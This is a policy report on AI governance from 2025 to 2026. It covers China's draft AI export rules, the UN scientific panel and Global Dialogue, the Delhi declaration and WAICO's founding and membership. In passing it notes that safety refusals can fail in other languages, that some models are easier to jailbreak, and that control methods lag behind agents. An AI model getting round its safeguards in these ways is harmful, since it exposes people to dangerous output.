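| Serve foreigners through an app, a website or a programming interface | No export licence |
| Share technology that is already public | No export licence |
| Release a new restricted model as open source | Automatic licence, almost on application |
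| Run a restricted model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Subject to export licensing |
| Export AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code | Prohibited |

The ministry gave safety as its first reason. It wanted to stop criminals and hostile groups from acquiring tools that could attack power grids or government systems, and to keep AI under human control. The ban on malicious-code technology fits that aim well, and the 2023 initiative had no real restriction of this kind.

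The draft's rules for general models fit a concern about misuse less well. Releasing a powerful model to everyone, including criminals, would need only an automatic licence, while installing the same model in one Indonesian hospital without releasing it publicly would need closer review. A government worried mainly about misuse would probably do the reverse. The draft makes more sense as a way to protect valuable technology and keep Chinese companies in charge of it. It also offers automatic licences for computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, so a country that wanted to own and run one itself could face a slower process.

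Rong's account supports this reading. It traces the push for controls largely to Manus, a Chinese-developed agent whose company moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta. China prohibited the sale in April 2026. Its concern was about an American buyer and had little to do with the developing countries it was courting.

### Can a buyer count on the supply?

China will probably keep releasing open models in the short term. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced on 22 October 2026 that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. In the same week, EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported the public release of Z.ai's newest weights.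 China also has a strong commercial reason to keep releasing models openly, since openness has been their main advantage over American rivals.

It is less certain over several years. The ministry that makes licences automatic can stop doing so, and the companies may decide to sell their best models instead of giving them away. A government could keep every model it had already downloaded, but without updates these would fall behind within months. It would also need its own engineers to repair newly discovered weaknesses.

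American sanctions can also disrupt the supply of Chinese AI. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry protested against US sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Sanctions can make banks and cloud companies reluctant to deal with a model's developer, although they cannot remove copies that users have already downloaded.

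China's procedure was more orderly than the American one. China published a draft, explained the exemptions and invited comments, whereas Anthropic's foreign users had no warning of the American order of June 2026. But developing countries had no vote in either process, and both governments kept the final decision for themselves.

The commerce ministry promised extra help with technology exports for capacity-building, technology sharing and joint rule-making among members of WAICO, the organization China had founded three months earlier. If the final rules keep this preference, countries that stay out of WAICO could get slower access to restricted Chinese technology, so joining would be less voluntary than it looks.

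## August 2025 to July 2026: The UN panel, the UN dialogue and the Delhi summit

On 26 August 2025, a month after China and the United States published rival action plans, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly AI meeting open to every member state. World leaders had promised both in the Global Digital Compact. Over the next eleven months, the Assembly voted on the panel's members, India hosted an AI summit in New Delhi, and the first yearly meeting took place in Geneva. On each occasion, China and the United States could show developing countries their views on who should govern AI.

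### Two bodies that cannot make rules

The terms are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Who takes part** | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity for three years | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society |
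| **Task** | Review research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects | Discuss safety, capacity gaps, human rights, open models and compatible rules |
| **Product** | One "non-prescriptive" report a year, with shorter briefs | A summary by the co-chairs after a meeting of up to two days |
| **Co-chairs** | One from a developed and one from a developing country | The same |

Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. The panel does not test models itself, so a health ministry could learn from it how medical models tend to fail, but not whether the model it plans to buy has those faults.

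The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, could produce more than a summary. Its co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" of the priorities for governing AI. These will feed into a review of the Compact in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. During the review, the Assembly may also decide whether the two bodies continue on their present terms.

Neither the UN panel nor the dialogue has its own budget. UN staff support them within existing resources, and the General Assembly encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose. Those contributions are also supposed to cover travel for people from developing countries, so whether a small country can attend may depend on a donor.

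### Who sits on the panel

UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose 40 names for the UN panel from more than 2,600 applications, which came from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations. No country could have more than two members. China, Germany and the United States each have two.

The members' countries appear in UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*, in a list from IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, and in Newswav's *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, which gives Europe 12 seats but overlooks the British member. Combining them gives this distribution:

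| Region | Members |
|---|---|
| Europe, with Russia and Türkiye | 13 |
| Asia and the Middle East | 11 |
| Africa | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 |
| North America | 3 |
| Oceania | 1 |

Seventeen of the panel's members (43%) come from Group of 77 countries other than China. Those countries make up about two-thirds of the UN's membership, but their share of the panel is much larger than the share developing countries had in the earlier initiatives that the High-level Advisory Body counted. Africa, which was almost absent from those initiatives, has a fifth of the seats.

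Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion* objects that more than two-thirds of the UN panel's members come from the Global North or hold a second nationality there, and that most studied at elite universities in North America and Europe. The published lists give one country per person, and by that count fewer than half come from the North, so the two-thirds figure depends on counting second nationalities. The point about universities is harder to answer, because nationality is only a rough guide to an expert's experience. An engineer from the Global South who has spent a career in California may know little about running a clinic on an unreliable power supply.

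### The vote of 12 February 2026

The United States could have opposed the AI resolution that created the two bodies in August 2025, but it let the General Assembly pass it without a vote. At the same meeting, it demanded a recorded vote on a text about a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

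The American position hardened within a month. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told a UN debate that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). American officials stayed away from the Dialogue's launch in New York the next day, 25 September, although Microsoft and Meta took part, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

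China did attend. Its deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI and said that governance could not belong only to wealthy nations (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). He also said he hoped that the Dialogue and WAICO, then only a Chinese proposal, would strengthen each other.

When Guterres's list came before the Assembly in February, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result:

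| Vote | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 117 | Including China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia |
| Against | 2 | Paraguay, United States |
| Abstained | 2 | Tunisia, Ukraine |
| Did not vote | 72 | |

The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said that Washington would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments could influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The overreach charge is weak, because the panel can't tell any government what to do. The transparency complaint is stronger, because although the UN had published its criteria, the Assembly voted on the list as a whole and could not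 reject individual candidates.

Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, over his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour and urged the panel's members to publish rules for writing reports and handling disagreements among themselves.

In the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), Uruguay backed the list and regretted that anyone had called a vote. It wanted the panel's advice to help developing countries build "technological autonomy". China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

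The result isolated Washington, but the 117 countries in favor were only 61% of the UN's membership. Countries miss votes for many reasons, including absence and unpaid dues, so the 72 that didn't vote were not necessarily making a point. Some, though, may have stayed out to avoid annoying either side.

### What the United States offered in Delhi

A week later, ministers and company executives met in New Delhi for the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park and the first in a developing country. Kratsios led a senior American delegation. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) rejects global governance and offers an alternative, which he calls "real AI sovereignty".

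By this he meant owning and using the best available technology for the benefit of one's own people. Kratsios thought no country could build the whole AI stack alone, so a government should adopt the best components now while its own companies developed theirs. He promised American infrastructure that would belong to the buyer, with sensitive data kept inside the country. The offers were these:

| Offer | What it would provide | What the announcement left open |
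|---|---|---|
| **National Champions Initiative** | A place for a partner country's leading AI companies in American export packages | How a company qualifies |
| **Finance** | A new World Bank fund and AI programmes at American lenders and aid agencies | The amounts and terms |
| **Tech Prosperity Corps** | Peace Corps volunteers with technical skills, to help put AI into public services | How many volunteers, and where |
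| **AI Agent Standards Initiative** | Industry-led standards for secure AI agents that work together | Whether foreign governments would have a say |

The finance and the volunteers address real obstacles. A health ministry that can afford a booking system may have nobody to connect it to its patient records. A volunteer engineer could do that, at least while the posting lasted. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) also lists the Small Business Administration as a source of finance. That agency serves American firms, so its programme would help sellers more directly than buyers.

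The National Champions Initiative was the most attractive part for countries with an AI industry, because Kratsios said no country would have to choose between American technology and its own. The Commerce Department's rules for the packages later proved narrower than that promise.

"Sovereignty" had several meanings in Delhi. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS, found that India meant building its own capability and France meant independence from concentrated technological power. The United States meant running the American stack under local control. China defines it as the right to choose AI products without having to take sides, and its ambassador repeated that definition in Geneva in July.

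Under the American definition, a country controls how it uses a system but not whether the supply continues. Basu reports that another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, told the summit that Washington wanted the world to use American technology at every layer of the stack, from chips to models. Four months later, the American government cut off every foreign user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days, which gave buyers reason to question Kratsios's promise of control.

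China kept a low profile at the Delhi summit. Its delegation was smaller than at the Paris summit a year earlier, and Vice-Minister Chen Jiachang mostly repeated existing positions. According to I-AIIG (2026), an institute at Tsinghua University, Chen presented the 2023 initiative and promised to carry out the UN resolution on capacity-building. IAPS noted that he promoted the coming Shanghai conference without mentioning WAICO. The Chinese New Year holiday may partly explain the low profile, and Beijing also had little reason to help India, a rival for leadership of the Global South, host a successful summit. Chinese experts did work on the summit's documents beforehand.

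### A declaration that everyone could sign

China and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The AI Impact Summit's list (2026) has 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Fortune (2026) counted 88 when the summit closed, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave 91.

Not counting China, 38 of the 87 countries that signed belong to the Group of 77, compared with eleven at Bletchley. Twelve are African, compared with three at Bletchley, though Nigeria, which signed then, did not sign this time. Russia and Ukraine both signed, as did Iran and Israel. Paraguay also signed, having just voted against the UN panel.

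The text was easy to sign because it committed the signatories to little. On access, they promised no money, chips or models. They recognized that AI should be more affordable and took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is voluntary and non-binding. In diplomatic language, to "take note" of a document is to acknowledge it without endorsing it.

The declaration contains even less on safety. The words "safety", "risk" and "human rights" do not appear in it. A section on "secure and trusted AI" supports industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and policies that "enable innovation". It also recognizes a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. This could help a regulator in Dhaka who wants to test a chatbot in Bengali but can't afford to design the tests. The declaration does not mention frontier models, which were the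 focus of the Bletchley summit.

The companies' promises weakened in the same way. At the Seoul summit in 2024, developers promised to define intolerable risks and not to release models that posed them, though several never published the plans they had promised. In Delhi they promised to share data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. The language tests benefit developing countries, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in Swahili, but they are no substitute for a limit on what a company may release.

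The United States had refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025. It could sign the Delhi declaration because the text placed no obligations on American companies and fitted Kratsios's preference for voluntary, industry-led measures. The summit brought together far more developing countries than Bletchley had, but its declaration contained much less about safety than Bletchley's.

### Geneva, July 2026

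The first Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July. Guterres said 193 nations were taking part, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163. That was still by far the widest gathering of governments on AI. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026) notes that African participants complained that rich countries often refuse visas to African experts.

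The scientific panel presented its first report there. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, summarize the findings:

- The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.
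- The length of software task that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind.
- The divide between countries comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as unequal access to it.

The panel made no policy recommendations because its co-chairs thought these would politicize the evidence. Leaving them out probably protects the panel from a repeat of February's argument, but it also leaves governments to decide how to handle AI agents that nobody can reliably control.

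Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to test them, and safety tests for any AI system that children can use. He also said that he would soon propose a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and computing power, and that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN training network (the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*).

In the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. In its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), the Group of 77 told the meeting that AI was "first and foremost, a development issue". It accepted human oversight, transparency and accountability as essential, but said that countries needed practical support to implement them. It wanted capacity-building to go beyond isolated courses and to strengthen regulators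 and universities. Many of the training places that China has offered would fall short of that standard, as would the American volunteers.

China's ambassador, Jia Guide, spoke mainly about capacity-building and the UN's role. The American speaker, White House adviser Katie Strickland, talked about adoption, economic growth and industry's place as a full partner in shaping standards.

The meeting's formal product was the co-chairs' summary. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs found "emerging convergence" on AI's promise for development, the need to close capacity divides, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for cooperation. No government took on a new duty. At a later discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe, some experts saw the Geneva meeting as the first real opportunity for developing countries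 to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract.

### Would global governance hold developing countries back?

Kratsios argued in Delhi that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and isolates developing countries from the AI economy. His point about established companies is a standard one about regulation. A test that costs a million dollars would barely affect Google but would bankrupt a start-up in Nairobi. If every country had to apply the same test, the start-up would have to pay for it even if its own government thought the risk was small.

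He added that governance should be local because countries have different needs, and that central control could serve tyranny. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) notes that the American AI Action Plan had made a related charge, that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Delay could also leave the Global South further behind. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in Geneva that 27% of people in the Global North used AI, compared with 15% in the Global South, and that the gap was growing.

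Guterres replied that the lack of common rules is itself expensive. If Kenya, Ghana and Senegal each require a different test, the Nairobi start-up must pay for three tests to sell in all three countries, whereas with one agreed test it would pay once. He also argued that people trust aircraft and medicines because governments hold the makers to account. The South Centre, an organization of developing countries, raised a different objection in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It warned that developing countries could become more dependent on foreign AI, including systems trained on their own data, and that a handful of large economies could not decide the rules alone.

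Kratsios's own speech also weakens the claim that regulation is what isolates poor countries. He named finance and technical skills as additional barriers for developing countries, and the Group of 77 gave much the same diagnosis. Washington and the Group agree more about access than their votes suggest. They mainly disagree about whether developing countries should help make the rules.

The American case is strongest against a UN regulator with the power to license models, but no such regulator exists. It could be slow, and authoritarian governments would have votes in it. The case has little force against a two-day meeting and a panel that reviews research. Local governance also needs the kind of evidence that the panel collects, because a country such as Malawi cannot judge the risks of a frontier model from domestic evidence alone.

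### The "empty chair"

The record up to July 2026 supports only part of the common claim among commentators that Washington has left a gap in AI diplomacy and Beijing is filling it. CSIS, an American think tank, wrote in 2025 of a "leadership vacuum" that China appeared ready to fill.

| Occasion | United States | China | Who led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation of the two bodies, August 2025 | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus | Costa Rica and Spain |
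| Launch of the Dialogue, September 2025 | Absent | Deputy minister spoke in support | The Assembly's president |
| Vote on the panel, February 2026 | Forced the vote and lost | Voted in favour | The Secretary-General |
| Delhi summit, February 2026 | Senior delegation, several new offers | Small delegation, little new | India |
| Geneva dialogue, July 2026 | White House adviser spoke | Ambassador spoke | El Salvador and Estonia |

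The United States was absent on one occasion but attended the others, and in Delhi it was much more active than China. But it no longer supported the common institutions it had helped to build as recently as 2024. It hoped instead to set standards through widespread use of American AI, and Kratsios said that more than three-quarters of the billion people on the leading American AI platforms were outside the United States.

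China gained from the contrast with the United States. It could vote with the majority and echo the Group of 77 while giving up almost nothing, since neither body can restrict a Chinese company. But smaller states did most of the organizing, and China got two seats on the panel, the same number as the United States, which had voted against it. As of May 2026, according to Basu, developing countries had not backed Beijing's proposed new institutions.

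The United States has not ruled out all cooperation either. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, called the administration "highly skeptical" of supranational bodies but saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. The administration had not yet decided how to cooperate.

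## July 2026: The founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, nine days after the UN's first dialogue on AI closed in Geneva, representatives of 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had previously invited developing countries to sponsor a resolution, attend a workshop or use a model. With WAICO, it is asking them to make a larger commitment by joining a permanent organization that it proposed and hosts.

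### From Li Qiang's speech to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on 26 July 2025 in a keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the day China published its action plan. The proposal had few practical details. Ma Zhaoxu, of the foreign ministry, said the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. At the same conference Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, supported a different kind of body, an international consortium on the technology's emerging risks.

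Xi Jinping took up the proposal on 1 November 2025, at the APEC summit of Pacific Rim economies in South Korea. On 17 June 2026, Chinese officials announced at a press conference on global governance that preparations were speeding up, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the project that day as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide.

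The treaty was ready a month later. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister, and Russia sent a senior presidential aide, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, and diplomats posted to China signed for the other six, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance.

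Signing a treaty usually shows that a government intends to join it, but many states are bound only once they have also ratified it, often by a vote in parliament. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The legislature's one-sentence decision states no reservation exempting China from any part of the agreement. China was the first member to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*.

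WAICO was not yet fully operational at that point. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China would work to get it running (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*). Neither EconoTimes nor Mchunu names a head, a budget or a date for the Council's first meeting.

### Aims and organs

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* gives the fullest public summary of the agreement. Under the agreement, WAICO's Council makes decisions and the Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies. Any state may join, and the Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers.

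SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO's work. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Priority | What it covers | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| **Capacity-building** | Policy exchanges, technological cooperation, training and joint research | Engineers from Zambia's telecoms regulator spend six months at a laboratory in Shanghai |
| **Matching supply and demand** | Industrial cooperation, open-source projects and practical uses of AI | Mozambique's agriculture ministry describes a crop disease, and a company in another member state offers a tool to identify it |
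| **Support for the UN** | Carrying out the Global Digital Compact and the UN's development goals, and promoting fairer global governance | Members agree on a joint position before the next UN dialogue |

The matching service resembles the American "menu" of export packages, except that suppliers and buyers would belong to the same organization. SESEC points out that most members have limited technology of their own. Chinese companies would therefore probably supply most of the technology, though Brazilian or Malaysian firms could also gain customers.

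Safety is among WAICO's stated aims. The foreign ministry says the organization should help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". SESEC adds that it should reduce risks and promote AI that is secure, ethical and trustworthy. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a regional communications body of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

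The work on standards could do more for safety than the organization's other functions. A common test for medical models, for example, would save developers money, but its effect on safety would depend on what it measured and whether members enforced it.

In their short summaries of the treaty, the foreign ministry, SESEC and RCC do not mention any power to inspect laboratories, any standards that members must adopt, or any duties for companies that build AI. They could have left out a minor clause, but it is hard to believe that all three would have left out a power to inspect Chinese laboratories, which would be the most remarkable provision in the treaty.

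They also do not give the voting rule, the source of funds or the terms for leaving, all of which will affect how much say the smaller members have. If the Council decides by consensus, either Dominica or China could block a standard that every other member wanted. Under majority voting, the others could outvote China. Votes weighted by financial contributions would favour whoever pays most. Money could matter even if votes were equal, because a Secretariat in Shanghai funded mainly by China would have good reason to avoid offending it.

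The organization looks open to fewer kinds of participants than the UN's dialogue. SESEC describes observer status only for states and intergovernmental organizations, while the UN's dialogue also admits companies, researchers and civil society. A Kenyan group that opposes police use of face recognition could speak in Geneva, but in Shanghai it would have to persuade the Kenyan government to raise the matter, unless the Council creates another way for such groups to take part.

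China has also changed what it says WAICO should do first. In 2025 Ma expected it to start with guidelines. By November 2026 Guo was promising a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building in the Global South. The change makes WAICO easier to join, since governments disagree much more about rules than about training. But guidelines were the part of the original plan closest to a safety regime, and China no longer puts them first.

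### Who joined

The table, based on SESEC's list, shows the 37 countries that had signed by the end of July. SESEC counts Russia as Asian, but the table puts it in Europe.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 15 |
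| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | 4 |

By November the foreign ministry counted 38 members, though neither EconoTimes nor Mchunu names the newest. The ministry called all 38 "founding members", the title it had given the first 29 in July. Some founding members therefore signed a text that was already finished, so the title does not prove that a country helped write the agreement.

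Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all of the first 29 signatories as countries of the Global South and includes Russia among its examples. The introduction to *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak Asia think tank CEIAS, also describes them all this way. But the founders include three European states, Belarus, Russia and Serbia, as one expert in the collection notes. None of the three belongs to the Group of 77, and UNCTAD's regional classification does not count them as developing.

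Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan are also outside the Group of 77, although UNCTAD classifies them as developing. Leaving out China, 22 of the first 29 signatories belong to the Group, as do 29 of the 37. WAICO is therefore mostly an organization of developing countries, but only about a fifth of the Group had joined by the end of July.

SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Their share of the population is closer to 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

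Some members risked more than others by joining. Under the Biden administration's chip quotas, nine members besides China could buy no advanced American chips: Belarus, Cambodia, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Russia, Sudan and Venezuela. Joining a Chinese organization was an easy choice for them. Brazil, Kenya, Malaysia and South Africa had more American business to lose, so their signatures are better evidence that WAICO appeals to countries with alternatives.

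Countries have joined WAICO without leaving other groups, which looks more like hedging than a change of sides. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the OECD-linked Global Partnership on AI. SESEC considers WAICO a developing-country counterpart to that body. Kenya had already joined the American-led network of AI safety institutes, and Zambia had sponsored both UN resolutions of 2024.

### Who stayed out

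India is the most conspicuous absentee. All nine other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization had signed by the end of July. India competes with China for leadership of the Global South and had little reason to support a Chinese organization. Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which belong to BRICS along with India, also stayed out.

Several other countries with active AI policies did not sign. Of the eleven developing countries that attended the Bletchley summit, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya signed, but Chile, India, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates did not. Within ASEAN, seven of the eleven members joined. No Pacific island state signed.

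The absence of the United States, Britain, Japan and every EU country also matters for safety, because American companies build most frontier models and WAICO's decisions would not apply to them directly. Its members could still refuse to buy models that failed an agreed test, whoever made them. The smaller members would need the staff and equipment to run the test, or enough trust in another member's results.

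### What Xi and Guterres meant by inclusion

Xi opened the World AI Conference on 17 July, the day after the signing. Bilal Habib Qazi, an analyst at the Institute of Regional Studies in Islamabad, noted in Asia Times that it was Xi's first in-person appearance there. Xi described WAICO as a major step in answering the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He wanted AI to be a "symphony" of international cooperation rather than a solo performance by one country.

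In the reported parts of his speech, Xi treated inclusion mostly as access to AI. He offered training places, cooperation centres and a weather-warning tool, and urged the world to seize the opportunity of open-source AI. A country could be included in this sense, with its farmers, doctors and officials able to use the technology, and still have no influence over the rules.

Xi also said that China would improve its laws, application standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Chatham House reports that he called for technological monitoring and emergency response systems too. It adds that in China, "human control" of AI means control by Communist Party bodies such as the internet regulator. Neither account reports that Xi gave WAICO a role in this work,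 which suggests that he saw safety mainly as a job for national governments.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had attended the signing, spoke after Xi opened the conference. He said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needed a seat at the table. Inclusion in this sense means a share in decisions, which is more demanding than access. WAICO falls far short of that standard, since its 38 members are less than a quarter of the number of countries that sent delegations to Geneva.

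Guterres also called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. The phrase was reported by Xinhua, a state news agency with a strong incentive to select friendly remarks, and it falls short of an endorsement. Still, Qazi thought that the Secretary-General's presence gave WAICO some international legitimacy that a purely Chinese programme would lack. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, went further and predicted that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI.

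The treaty refers to the UN Charter, but WAICO is independent of the UN. China Economic Review, drawing on the Chinese magazine Caixin, described it as a push to shape the governance of technology "outside the United Nations system". This is in tension with China's insistence that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. A practical explanation is that in Shanghai, China could start with the governments that wanted to join and let the others decide later. In the General Assembly, any government can demand changes or a vote, as the United States had done in February over the scientific panel.

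### What the organization is for

Because WAICO has done very little so far, experts have had to infer its purpose from China's speeches and record and from the organization's membership.

Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, judged from the evidence available in August that WAICO mostly brought together AI projects that China already ran with individual countries. She thinks it may be a mistake to start by treating it as a rule-making body. Little was known about its funding or specific plans, and other recent Chinese initiatives had been similarly vague. Xi's offers in Shanghai support Blablová's view, because China could provide the training, the centres and the weather tool without a new organization. Before the signing, Basu had likewise expected China to use WAICO to expand and consolidate its existing AI centres, such as those for BRICS and Laos.

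The World AI Cooperation Organization can be useful to its members even if it only brings existing Chinese programs together. Togo could deal with one office instead of several Chinese ministries and companies. If members compared their contracts, Togo might learn that Lesotho had got a better price. The Chinese commerce ministry's promise of extra help with technology exports is a separate benefit of membership.

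Blablová expects China's standards to spread more through equipment and models than through documents. A ministry that builds its services on Qwen, for example, starts with whatever safeguards and political restrictions Alibaba built into the model. Blablová also thinks WAICO could improve safety by encouraging stricter testing, since studies have found that some leading Chinese models are easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. This is the most specific safety benefit that any of these experts identifies, but China would have to accept tests that might embarrass its own companies.

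Chatham House puts more weight on rules. It argues that China is courting Global South countries for their support in setting international AI norms, and that other governments listen to China because of the quality of its models. Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, just before the conference. A Chinese official privately told Chatham House that Beijing planned to expand WAICO's membership greatly.

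Ma's promise of guidelines in 2025 and the function of harmonizing standards both support this reading. But Chatham House cites no rule that WAICO has drafted. Good models also do not give their maker authority over other countries' laws; millions of developers, for example, use American software without wanting the US government to regulate them.

Michael Caster, who heads the China programme at the free-speech organization ARTICLE 19, explains that institutions might gain influence without formal rules by bringing governments together, training officials, coordinating research and building lasting networks, which gradually shape what people accept as good practice. For example, an official from Cameroon who learned Chinese risk categories in Shanghai might copy them into a national law even though no treaty required it. WAICO would not need to replace other forums to have this effect, since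 its members could promote the same ideas in them.

Caster worries about this because China's idea of sovereignty leaves little room for international human rights law, and calls Serbia's membership a "wake-up call" for Europe. The argument rests on China's record in other forums, because WAICO has none of its own, and Caster accepts that China's bid for leadership is still more aspiration than impact. How far that bid succeeds will also depend on the members. Brazil and South Africa have courts and civil society groups that could challenge a borrowed law.

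In May 2026, Basu expected China to use WAICO to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. That is still plausible, although Basu's finding that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institutions is out of date since the signing. Thirty-eight states have about a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly. They could not pass a resolution alone, but they could draft one and recruit other states to support it, as China did in 2024.

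The Group of 77 weakens this theory because it already coordinates developing countries' positions and has far more members than WAICO. WAICO would be more useful to China for positions that the whole Group would not accept, or for working with Russia, which is not in the Group. If WAICO's members bring a shared text to the second UN dialogue in May 2027, Basu was probably right.

Chinese and some Southern commentators emphasize what members gain. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, credits WAICO with strengthening the Global South's "representation and voice". Qazi argues that many developing countries have watched a handful of American and Chinese companies compete, with few ways to influence the rules they would later have to follow. In Qazi's view, an invitation to help write those rules is worth taking seriously for these countries,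 even if it comes from Beijing and suits Beijing's interests. Qazi also values the offer of training and cooperation centres, rather than just investment with political conditions attached.

Qazi calls the project a fairly conventional exercise in great-power diplomacy and wants to see the promised centres and technology before giving China credit. A seat also matters little if its holder cannot change the outcome. One good test of members' influence would be whether Kenya could put a proposal that Chinese companies disliked on the Council's agenda and win. Such a proposal might be a duty to report serious AI accidents to every member.

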